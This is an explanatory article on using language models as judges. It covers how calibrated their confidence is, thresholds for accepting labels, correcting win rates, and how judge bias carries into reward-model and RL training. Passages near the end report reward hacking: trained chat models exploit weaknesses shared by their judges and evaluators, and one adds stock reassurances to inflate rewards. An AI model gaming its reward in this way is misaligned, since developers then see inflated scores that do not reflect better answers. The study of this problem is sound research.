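*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* measured this effect using the standard deviation of the judge's probabilities, with one label set to 0 and the other to 1. This spread is 0 if the judge is certain and 0.5 if it is evenly split. When GPT-4o compared RewardBench pairs, the average spread was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. At those averages, the judge could have been evenly split on at most 13% of the pairs without reasoning and at most 0.4% with it. GPT-4o with reasoning still got about 11% of the pairs wrong.

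The same paper is known for its finding that reasoning often harms a judge, but that finding mainly concerns scoring. When judges gave each response a score and the researchers averaged over the possible scores, leaving out the reasoning was more accurate in 30 of 40 cases. When judges simply picked the better response, reasoning usually helped:

| Judge | RewardBench, with reasoning | RewardBench, without | MT-Bench, with reasoning | MT-Bench, without |
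| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 88.6% | 90.5% | 87.3% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2% | 68.6% | 80.0% | 76.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.9% | 59.1% | 73.5% | 65.5% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 69.7% | 48.8% | 75.4% | 33.4% |

GPT-4o on RewardBench is the only exception in the table. The effect on confidence also depended on the judge. Reasoning improved the Brier score of Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench from 0.214 to 0.187, because the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of spread. GPT-4o always had a better Brier score without reasoning. A critique does not always ruin calibration, since TruthfulJudge, the trained judge of misleading images, writes one and had a calibration error of 0.12.

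To get both a critique and a usable confidence, a developer can sample several critiques for each pair, half with the responses in each order, and average the resulting probabilities to estimate P(A) directly. If seven of ten critiques favour A, the estimate is about 0.70, with a standard error of about 0.14. That is precise enough to tell a firm label from a doubtful one, but not 0.70 from 0.80, and it takes ten times as much compute as one critique.

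The paper that measured the loss of spread didn't test this remedy. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence. It ran 14 judges on JudgeBench and compared the confidence each stated in one run with the share of ten runs that gave the majority label. The judges had to give the label before the explanation, so repeated runs gave an ordinary chat model no new reasoning to base its label on. But a model trained to reason before answering would produce a new reasoning trace each time.

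Repeated runs lowered the ECE of most of the models trained to reason. It fell from 0.31 to 0.15 for a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, from 0.27 to 0.18 for a similar Qwen model, and from 0.12 to 0.07 for DeepSeek-R1 itself, but rose slightly for o3-mini, from 0.16 to 0.18. It rose more for the two models not trained to reason, from 0.39 to 0.47 for GPT-4o and from 0.26 to 0.35 for GPT-4.1. This fits the idea that repeats are useful when they produce new reasoning. But the first three models also became more accurate with repeated runs, and higher accuracy alone lowers the ECE of an overconfident judge.

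### Stated numbers and token probabilities

In a March 2026 test on 490 pairs, *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* compared the judge's stated probability that A was better than B with the token probabilities of a plain A or B answer. The table groups the pairs by the probability given to A and shows how often A actually won.

| Probability range | Stated, average | A won | Token, average | A won |
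| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

The average error over the five rows is 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. The stated probabilities were still far from reliable. When the judge gave A a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, the average was 0.69, but A won only 46% of the time.

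These averages count every row equally, but ECE gives more weight to rows with more pairs. Most of the token probabilities were below 0.2 or above 0.8, where the errors were large, so their ECE was probably closer to 0.3. The write-up of the test doesn't identify the judge, so it's hard to know where else the result applies.

Stated numbers also separated the pairs better in this test, with A's win rate rising from 12% in the lowest range to 76% in the highest. This conflicts with Badshah and colleagues, who found stated numbers useless for separating pairs. The two tests used different questions and probably different judges. Asking directly for the probability that A is better may work better than using a scale from guess to certainty.

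Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities on eight judges. Stated confidence had the lower ECE for six, including GPT-4o (0.39 against 0.45) and GPT-4.1 (0.26 against 0.34). Token probabilities did better for DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral-Nemo.

The sizes of these errors are doubtful, though. Mistral-Nemo's accuracy was 20% on a choice between two responses, where guessing should give 50%, and the paper doesn't explain why. The study may have used JudgeBench's usual rule, which gives credit only if the judge is right in both orders. Under that rule, a judge that is right 80% of the time in each order, independently, would have an accuracy of 64%. If it gave every label a confidence of 80%, which is correct for a single order, it would appear to have a calibration error of 0.16. This problem affects comparisons between two sources for the same judge less than it affects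 the absolute figures.

Tian and colleagues' results also suggest that an overconfident judge's stated confidence can still help identify which of its judgments are more likely to be right. GPT-4.1 was right on 63% of all pairs, but on the 38% of pairs where its stated confidence was above 90% or below 10%, it was right 83% of the time.

The most pessimistic evidence comes from *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, which had four small open models compare search results and concluded that confidence isn't a useful sign of a reliable label. Average token confidence was nearly the same for right and wrong labels: 0.974 and 0.946 for Qwen3-8B, and 0.981 and 0.978 for Llama-3.2-3B. When swapping the two results changed a judge's choice, its confidence was above 0.95 in both orders about 75% of the time.

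I would not go that far.

The averages cover only pairs where the judge picked the same result in both orders, so the swap test had already removed many of the doubtful labels. Averages can also hide a difference when nearly all values are close to 1. If most right labels had a confidence of 0.999 and most wrong ones 0.98, the averages would look alike but the AUROC would be high. The paper doesn't report an AUROC. In Badshah and colleagues' tests, single-order token probabilities had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.80 on the three main test sets.

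The search results rule out a fixed threshold such as "accept every label above 0.95", which would accept almost everything. The self-contradictions are easier to deal with, because averaging the probabilities over the two orders brings the confidence to about 0.5.

### Setting a threshold with SCOPE

Badshah and colleagues built their method, SCOPE, on this average. Suppose a judge gives response X a probability of 0.95 when X comes first and 0.40 when it comes second. The average is 0.675, so the label is X. The method then measures uncertainty by entropy:

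H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

For p = 0.675, the entropy is 0.91 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for an even split. If the judge had given X 0.95 in both orders, the entropy would have been 0.29 bits. Entropy falls as the average moves away from 0.5, so limiting entropy is the same as setting a minimum confidence, which the developer can do without computing logarithms.

The harder question is where to put the limit. The developer first chooses an acceptable error rate, α, for the labels that the judge keeps. Next, they run the judge on a calibration set, which is a set of pairs with gold labels, and count the accepted labels (k) and the wrong ones among them (m) at each possible threshold. SCOPE picks the threshold that accepts the most labels while satisfying

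(m + 1) / k ≤ α

The rule adds one imaginary mistake to the count, as a safety margin. Here is an invented example with 200 calibration pairs and α = 10%:

| Minimum average probability | Accepted (k) | Wrong (m) | (m + 1) / k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 60 | 2 | 5.0% |
| 0.85 | 110 | 8 | 8.2% |
| 0.75 | 150 | 14 | 10.0% |
| 0.65 | 180 | 24 | 13.9% |
| 0.50 | 200 | 34 | 17.5% |

The developer would accept labels with an average probability of at least 0.75 and set aside the rest, including the pair at 0.675.

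The argument for the rule uses a running total. Each accepted label adds 0.1 if it is right and subtracts 0.9 if it is wrong, so an error rate of exactly 10% gives a total of zero. At the chosen threshold, 136 right labels add 13.6 and 14 wrong ones subtract 12.6, which leaves 1.0. One new label can subtract at most 0.9, so the total stays positive even if that label is wrong. If the new pair is no different from the calibration pairs, it should be expected to add to the total too, which would keep the error rate below 10%.

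The published proof has a gap, however. It assumes the developer fixed the threshold in advance, but the method picks a threshold at which the calibration pairs happened to do well. Suppose a judge is wrong on 12% of pairs and its confidence is random. Then 12% of the accepted labels will be wrong at any threshold. But the ten most confident calibration pairs will all be right 28% of the time, which is enough to satisfy the rule. The method will therefore sometimes accept this judge's labels, even though their error rate is above the promised 10%.

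In practice, the rule worked well when the confidences were informative. Badshah and colleagues tested four judges on three test sets, randomly splitting each set into calibration and test halves 1,000 times. With a target of 10%, the average error rate among accepted labels was between 9.7% and 9.9%.

Those rates are averages across splits, but a developer calibrates only once. For Skywork-Critic, a specialised judge, the average on MT-Bench was 9.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points, so nearly half of the splits probably went over 10%. A developer who can't accept that risk should set a target below the rate they need.

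### What exchangeability demands

Even a sound version of the argument would need the calibration pairs and the new pairs to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. This holds if a developer shuffles one pool of pairs, has people label the first 200 and runs the judge on the rest. It fails if the new pairs have harder prompts, come from a different chat model or need a different judging prompt. It also fails if the developer trains a model on the labels, then judges that model's responses with the old threshold.

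Badshah and colleagues calibrated a threshold on one test set and applied it to another. A threshold from RewardBench, where the judges make fewer mistakes, led to error rates of 15% to 20% on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, against a target of 10%. In the other direction, the error rate was only 4% to 7%, so the judge rejected many labels that the developer could have kept. The judge's output doesn't show when a threshold no longer fits, so the developer needs fresh gold labels to find out.

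### How many labels survive

The share of labels that the judge keeps depends on the judge and the difficulty of the pairs. These are the averages at a target of 10%:

| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25% | 59% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50% | 89% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50% | 98% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54% | 94% | 58% |

Qwen2.5-32B was wrong on only about 11% of RewardBench pairs to begin with, which makes the 98% less impressive. On JudgeBench, Qwen2.5-7B kept 2% of its labels and Qwen2.5-14B kept 11%. The share of labels kept also depends heavily on the target. On MT-Bench, Llama-3.1-70B kept 79% of its labels at a target of 15%, but only 7% at a target of 5%.

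The paper reports that SCOPE accepts up to 2.4 times as many labels as simpler methods. That figure comes from Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench, where a threshold chosen without SCOPE's safety margin kept 10% of the labels. The simpler method used token probabilities from one order, while SCOPE averaged them over both orders. With the same confidence scores, a safety margin can only reduce the number of labels kept, so the gain must come from judging each pair in both orders.

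*Trust or Escalate* sets its threshold by a stricter rule, based on a statistical upper limit on the error rate. When simulated annotators were used to measure confidence, the rule kept 17% to 23% of labels on MT-Bench. Much of the shortfall arises because this confidence measure has only three levels, so in practice the rule could accept only the pairs on which all five runs agreed.

A calibration set of about 200 pairs seems to be enough. The method kept 50% of Llama-3.1-70B's MT-Bench labels with 200 pairs, compared with 55% with 1,000. Mistakes in the gold labels lower this share more. When Badshah and colleagues randomly reversed 5% of the calibration labels, the share fell from 55% to 15%, and with 10% reversed it fell to 2%. The method stayed safe because it counted the extra errors against the judge and rejected more labels. But people disagree about far more than 5% of ordinary chat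 pairs, so a 10% error target may be out of reach if each gold label is one person's opinion.

### Sending the rest to people

The labels that SCOPE rejects are wrong much more often than the ones it keeps. With both orders averaged, Llama-3.1-70B was wrong on 23.3% of MT-Bench pairs. SCOPE kept 54% of the labels, and about 10% of those were wrong, which implies an error rate of about 39% among the rest.

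For 10,000 such pairs, a developer would need people to label about 4,600. If that is too many, it makes sense to start where a correction would help most. The expected benefit of asking a person is

chance that the judge is wrong × cost if it is wrong

A judge's confidence is at best a guide to how likely its label is to be right, not to how much a wrong label would matter. A judge may be equally unsure about a pair of harmless travel tips and a pair in which one response gives a correct drug dose and the other a dangerous one. A human reviewer's time is better spent on the drug doses.

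*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* reports a test in which a judge scored four responses to each of 500 prompts and picked the best. The gap between the top two scores was almost useless for deciding which prompts to send to a better source of labels, because it was nearly always zero. Asking the judge for a 95% range around each score worked better. When only a quarter of the prompts could be sent, choosing those with wide ranges captured 26% of the greatest possible benefit, compared with 5% for the gap between scores.

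The ranges were badly calibrated, since only 74% of them contained the reference score. They were still useful because they tended to be wider where a mistake would lead to a larger loss. Their width had a correlation of only 0.08 with whether the judge was wrong, but 0.34 with the size of the loss when it was. The variation between five scores of the same response predicted the benefit about as well.

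If the judge's confidence is low because a prompt has no clear best response, one person's opinion adds little. It would be better to ask several people or record a tie.

### Combining several judges

A developer can also use confidence to combine judges. If two judges are well calibrated, make independent mistakes and have no prior reason to expect either response to win, the developer can multiply their odds. If one judge is 80% confident in X (odds of 4 to 1) and the other is 70% confident in X (2.33 to 1), the combined odds are 9.33 to 1, or about 90%.

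If the judges are overconfident, this calculation greatly overstates the combined confidence. Suppose two judges each give 95% confidence but are right only 75% of the time. Multiplying their stated odds of 19 to 1 gives a confidence of 99.7%, when the correct figure is 90%. The developer should therefore recalibrate each judge on gold labels first. A lack of independence is harder to fix, because language models often share weaknesses. If two judges prefer longer responses, their agreement on a long response is weak evidence that it is better.

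Tian and colleagues tested several ways of combining judges on JudgeBench. A simple majority vote was right on 80.0% of pairs, and weighting the votes by stated confidence gave the same accuracy. The best weighted vote reached 81.7%.

Another model, called a fuser, can also read the judges' labels, confidences and explanations before making its own choice. With Qwen3-235B as the fuser, accuracy was 86.3% and the ECE was 0.06, compared with 77.4% and 0.12 when the same model judged alone. It overruled the majority correctly on 34 pairs and wrongly on 12. GPT-4o did much worse as the fuser. It overruled the majority correctly on 6 pairs and wrongly on 112, which reduced its accuracy to 49.7%.

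DeepSeek-R1 alone, run ten times on each pair, reached 85.4% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.07. It got only three fewer pairs right than the best fuser, so a developer with one strong reasoning judge should try running it several times before paying for a panel.

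## Turning labels into a win rate or training data

A judge can mislabel a fifth of the pairs and still give the right win rate if its mistakes in favour of one model cancel out those in favour of the other. They rarely cancel out exactly, so a developer needs some human labels to estimate the remaining error. One-sided mistakes do more harm in training, because the new model learns to repeat whatever the wrong labels favour.

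### Correcting a win rate

Suppose a judge compares a new model with an old one. The true win rate, θ, is the share of pairs on which people prefer the new model's response. The judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the share of those pairs on which it also picks the new model. Its specificity, q₀, is the share of the other pairs on which it picks the old model. On average, the judge reports a win rate of

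p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

The first term is the new model's deserved wins and the second is its undeserved ones. For a judge with q₁ = 0.85 and q₀ = 0.75, this gives:

| True win rate | Judge's win rate |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 37% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 80% | 73% |

This judge favours the new model, since it misses 25% of the old model's wins and only 15% of the new model's. If the two models are equally good, the new one therefore gets a measured win rate of 55%. A 10-point gain in the true win rate raises the measured rate by only 6 points.

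Solving the equation for θ gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The formula dates from 1978, when it was used to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If the judge's labels give a win rate of 60%, the corrected win rate is 0.35 / 0.60 = 58.3%.

To estimate q₁ and q₀, the developer has people label a sample of pairs that the judge also labels. The judge has to use the same prompt and the same rule for ordering the responses on this sample as on the other pairs. If ties are allowed, the developer has to estimate a three-by-three table instead of two numbers, which takes more human labels.

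### How much uncertainty the correction adds

The corrected win rate is usually closer to the truth on average, but it is much less certain. Its variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here n is the number of pairs the judge labelled for the win rate. In the human-labelled sample, people preferred the new model on m₁ pairs and the old one on m₀. A weak judge makes the denominator small, which magnifies errors in the estimate. If q₀ and q₁ are both 0.6, dividing by 0.2 multiplies every error by five.

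Suppose the judge in the example labels 2,000 pairs, and people label a separate random sample of 200, preferring the new model on 117. The table compares four ways to estimate the win rate.

| Method | Standard error | 95% margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | 1.1 points | ±2.1 |
| Judge's labels, corrected with the formula | 5.0 points | ±9.7 |
| Human labels alone | 3.5 points | ±6.8 |
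| Judge's labels plus the average gap | 3.3 points | ±6.4 |

The uncorrected figure looks precise only because its margin leaves out the judge's errors. With the correction, the new model's 58.3% is no longer clearly above 50%. Even an unlimited number of judged pairs would reduce the standard error only from 5.0 to 4.6 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels. In Lee and colleagues' tests of six older models on Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and human votes on a tenth of the pairs, the 95% intervals were similarly wide, at 18 to 27 points.

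In this example, the developer would do better to ignore the judge and use the 200 human labels alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when the human labels alone do better than their formula. The best case for the judge is when the two models are equally good. Even then, if q₁ and q₀ are equal and the number of judged pairs is unlimited, both have to be at least about 0.854 for the judge to help. When both are 0.90, the judge helps for true win rates between about 17% and 83%.

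None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval data. The Arena result probably reflects the gold labels as much as the judges, since each label is one visitor's vote. On MT-Bench, human experts agreed with each other only 81% of the time, so a typical person might fail the same test.

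The last row of the table uses a simpler correction. The developer takes the average gap between the human labels and the judge's labels in the sample, and adds it to the judge's win rate. If people prefer the new model on 58.3% of the sample and the judge prefers it on 60%, the developer subtracts 1.7 points. This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, and here it does slightly better than human labels alone. Lee and colleagues accept that such methods can have lower variance, but prefer their own formula because it still works if the true win rate differs between the sample and the pairs being judged.

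### When the sample differs from the pairs judged

Suppose the developer reuses human labels from an earlier model, which people preferred on 75% of pairs. The judge would have preferred that model on 70%, so the average gap is +5 points. Adding 5 points to the judge's 60% for the current model gives 65%, but the true figure is 58.3%. The formula still gives 58.3% because q₁ and q₀ describe how the judge treats each kind of pair, which doesn't depend on how many pairs of each kind there are.

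The formula fails when q₁ and q₀ change. Suppose the current model writes longer answers than the earlier one and the judge favors longer answers, so q₁ rises to 0.92 and q₀ falls to 0.65. If the two models are equally good, the judge's labels give the current model a win rate of 63.5%. Correcting this with the old values gives 64.2%, which is slightly further from the true 50%.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style or the type of prompt could cause this, and suggest estimating q₁ and q₀ separately for groups such as short and long responses. Drawing a fresh random sample for every new model is safer, but the simpler correction also works with such a sample. Length-controlled win rates don't solve the problem, because they remove the effect of length whether or not people share the judge's preference about length. Even a perfectly corrected win rate applies only to the opponent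 it was measured against, since preferences can be non-transitive.

### How labels train a model

A reward model trained on the judge's labels usually follows the Bradley-Terry model, with responses as the competitors. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the standard loss:

loss = −ln σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here r₁ is the score of the chosen response, r₂ is the score of the rejected one, and σ(r₁ − r₂) is the predicted probability that the chosen response wins. If r₁ − r₂ is 2, that probability is about 88%. Training reduces the loss by raising r₁ relative to r₂.

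Direct preference optimisation uses the same loss, but a response's score depends on how much more likely the model has become to write it since training began. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) points out that the pairs stay fixed while the model changes, so the labels may no longer cover the kind of response the model writes. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new responses, and a reward model or the judge itself scores them.

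### Why a small consistent bias does more harm than random error

Suppose a judge labels 1,000 pairs of equally good answers, where one answer in each pair has bullet points. If the judge guesses, each style wins about half the time, and a reward model trained on the labels learns to score the two styles equally. If the judge picks the answer with bullet points 55% of the time, the reward model learns to score answers with bullet points higher by ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20.

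More labels don't correct a judge's bias, because they only measure the same preference more precisely. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves a similar point for reinforcement learning: averaging over more samples reduces noise in the rewards but not systematic bias.

Reinforcement learning then amplifies the preference. It often includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original model. In the ideal case, the trained model writes each response with a probability proportional to

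original probability × exp(reward / β)

With β = 0.1, an advantage of 0.20 multiplies the odds of bullet points by about 7.4. A model that used them in 20% of its answers would go on to use them in 65%, even though bullet points made the answers no better and the judge preferred them only slightly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes the same argument about models that agree with users' mistaken beliefs. The people who label the data slightly favor agreement, and training amplifies that preference.

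Random label errors weaken the training signal but don't change its direction. If correct answers win 80% of pairs and a fifth of the labels flip at random, correct answers still win 68%. Position bias acts much like random error if the developer randomises the order of the responses, because the order is then unrelated to their content. Length bias can't be randomised away like this.

Most experiments on this question use mathematics and code, where a checker marks each response right or wrong, so they apply only indirectly to pairwise judges. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds in theory that the model learns the task if q₁ + q₀ − 1 is positive and learns the opposite if it is negative. This expression is the denominator of the win-rate correction, but here q₁ and q₀ describe how well the checker recognises right and wrong responses.

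Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B to write code and deliberately corrupted its rewards. Reversing all the test results for a random 20% of prompts lowered the score by less than one point, although, given the uncertainty, the loss could be almost three. Reversing the results of 10% of individual responses lowered the best score by about four points. In single runs where a language model predicted the test results, the best score was 0.871 with a 30B model and 0.704 with a 4B one, compared with 0.900 with the real tests.

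*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of this kind. Random errors mostly slowed learning, though Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in one study when 30% of rewards were reversed. Errors that the model could learn to trigger were much worse, and sometimes caused a collapse even when rare at first. In one arithmetic experiment, a single such error, planted deliberately, reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%.

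There is some evidence from pairwise labels too. Mukherjee and Sitaram used direct preference optimisation to train small models on a judge's labels for the adversarial LLMBar pairs, where the judge was right only 53% of the time. On new pairs, a 1.5B model scored 46.3% after training on the judge's labels, 78.7% after training on labels from a probe, and 82.5% after training on gold labels. The 46.3% is below chance, but with 80 test pairs that could easily be luck. A 3B model trained on the judge's labels scored 62.5%. On the easier RewardBench 2 pairs, models trained on the judge's labels scored at most about five points lower than those trained on gold labels.

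### Hard labels, soft labels and discarded pairs

A hard label records only which response won. A soft label uses the judge's confidence, c, as the target:

loss = −c ln σ(r₁ − r₂) − (1 − c) ln(1 − σ(r₁ − r₂))

This loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals c. A developer can also discard pairs below a confidence threshold and use hard labels for the rest. The table shows each method's target score difference for a single pair.

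| Judge's confidence | Hard label | Soft label | Discard below 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | As large as possible | 2.94 | As large as possible |
| 0.80 | As large as possible | 1.39 | As large as possible |
| 0.55 | As large as possible | 0.20 | Pair not used |

Hard labels give the same weight to a pair the judge was almost guessing on as to one it was almost certain about. In a large dataset this does less harm than you would expect from the table, because similar pairs have conflicting labels and the reward model settles somewhere in between. It does more harm when a model trains for long enough to memorise individual pairs. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates how likely each label is to be right during training, so it doesn't treat them all as equally certain.

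Soft labels keep the most information, but only if the confidence is calibrated. In the March 2026 comparison of stated and token probabilities, the judge was right on only 61% of a group of pairs where its average token probability was 0.98. Used as soft labels, these probabilities would set a target score difference of about 3.9, when the judge's accuracy justified only 0.45. A developer should recalibrate the confidence on gold labels before using it for soft labels.

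Discarding low-confidence pairs requires less precise confidence, since it only has to rank the pairs correctly. But even the ranking can be wrong. On the adversarial LLMBar pairs, the judges' own confidence was worse than chance at identifying wrong verdicts. Discarding also removes the close pairs, which could teach a model the finest distinctions.

An October 2026 paper on rubric-based rewards, also titled *Judging the Judges*, warns that dropping cases where several judges disagree can remove those where one judge correctly notices a safety problem that the others miss. Dropping these cases also doesn't remove any bias that the judges share. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

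None of the three methods removes a consistent bias, such as a bias toward long answers, because the judge can be confident in its biased labels. Soft labels make sense if the developer has checked that the judge's confidence is calibrated, and discarding pairs makes sense if there are enough to spare. If the confidence is unreliable, a reasonable fallback is to use hard labels on pairs where the judge chose the same response in both orders.

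### Constitutional AI and what replaced clamping

Anthropic ran into the problem of extreme confidence in *Constitutional AI* (2022), an early and influential use of a model's labels for training. A language model chose the less harmful response in each pair, following a principle picked at random from a list of 16. It labelled 182,831 pairs, and people supplied another 135,296 labels for helpfulness. Anthropic trained a reward model on both sets, then used it to train the assistant.

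When the judge answered directly, its token probabilities were fairly well calibrated, and using them as soft labels worked much better than using hard labels. When it reasoned first, the probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, and a model trained on these near-certain labels gave more extreme responses. Later judges' probabilities also move toward 0 or 1 when they write a critique first.

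To address this, the researchers clamped the probabilities. Limiting them to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and limiting them to between 40% and 60% helped more. The tighter limit turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.60, which reduces the target score difference from 4.6 to 0.41. Clamping doesn't recover the lost information, since a close call and an obvious one both become 0.60. It acts like a hard label with a smaller target score difference. The paper gives no measurements for the comparison and presents clamping as one of several changes that seemed to improve the responses.

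Clamping also didn't stop the assistant from overdoing what the reward model scored highly. With too much training, the assistant answered harmful prompts too harshly, or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to them.

The researchers noted that proper soft labels would require several samples of reasoning per pair. Developers can now average repeated judgments or use a score weighted by the judge's probabilities. In reinforcement learning, they can also sample a group of responses to each prompt and reward each one by its win rate against the others. With eight responses, even a judge that gives only hard labels produces rewards from 0/7 to 7/7.

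Many training methods then subtract the group's average reward and divide by the standard deviation. Clamping every label to 0.4 or 0.6 would make no difference to these methods, because it shrinks all the win rates by the same factor.

### Judges with and without reasoning in real training

Most tests of judges check only their labels. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained chat models with different judges and evaluated those models with a stronger judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b.

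Liu and colleagues used the stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, to label about 164,000 examples, then trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on them. Some of these judges gave a score from 0 to 9 directly. Others learned to reason before scoring, first by imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning traces and then through reinforcement learning. The Qwen3 judges supplied the rewards for training three small chat models, and gpt-oss-120b scored those models' answers to 1,000 new prompts. Its scores were not used as rewards, but they were not a fully independent check because the Qwen3 judges had been trained on its labels.

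The table shows each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b before this training alongside the scores gpt-oss-120b gave the chat models at the end. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance, and it also accounts for how far apart two scores are.

| Judge | Agreement | Chat models' final scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
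| 8B, reasoning, no imitation stage | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | High |

With the judges that didn't reason, the chat models' rewards climbed towards the maximum, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall, and a penalty for moving away from the original model didn't prevent it either. With the reasoning judges, both the rewards and the gpt-oss-120b scores kept rising.

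Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairwise judges, using Llama-3.1-8B as the chat model. The 8B judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b's labels on 90.0% of pairs without reasoning and 94.8% with it. The chat model again did badly when trained with the non-reasoning judge and well when trained with the reasoning judge. On Arena-Hard v2, judged by GPT-4.1, the model trained with the reasoning judge scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to the 92.4% and 86.8% of OpenAI's o3. Training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as training with scores.

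An 8B model from 2024 should not match o3. When Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the models trained with reasoning judges had learned to exploit weaknesses that gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 shared with the training judges. The high scores therefore show that the reasoning judges passed on gpt-oss-120b's preferences, including its mistakes, more faithfully. The study has no human ratings, so it provides no evidence that the answers were better.

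### Why accuracy on a fixed test set isn't enough

In the table above, the 4B reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b less than the 14B judge with rubrics did, but chat models trained with the 4B judge got much higher scores from gpt-oss-120b. A developer who chose by agreement would have picked the wrong judge, even if the only goal was a high score from gpt-oss-120b. RewardBench has the same problem, since among top reward models a higher score was associated with worse results in later training.

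A judge's accuracy counts every mistake equally, even though some kinds of mistake do more harm in training. If two judges are both right on 90% of pairs, one that always overrates confident answers will do more harm than one whose mistakes are scattered.

Accuracy on a fixed test set can understate how much a judge's flaw matters in training, because the test responses come from models that never trained against the judge. Suppose a judge overrates answers that end with a sweeping conclusion, and only 1% of test pairs include such an answer. Fixing the flaw would raise the judge's accuracy by at most one percentage point. But if a model trained with this judge learns to end every answer that way, the flaw affects every reward.

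Judges can also get worse as the responses improve. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one. They suspect the problem is worse than tests on fixed responses show, but note that nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

A better test is to train a small model with the judge and have people compare its answers with the original model's at several points during training. If the rewards keep rising while people's preference for the new answers levels off or falls, the developer should stop and measure the judge's errors again on the latest responses. A second language model is cheaper than people for frequent checks, but the results with gpt-oss-120b show that a second model can share the judge's weaknesses, so people should still read a sample of the answers.
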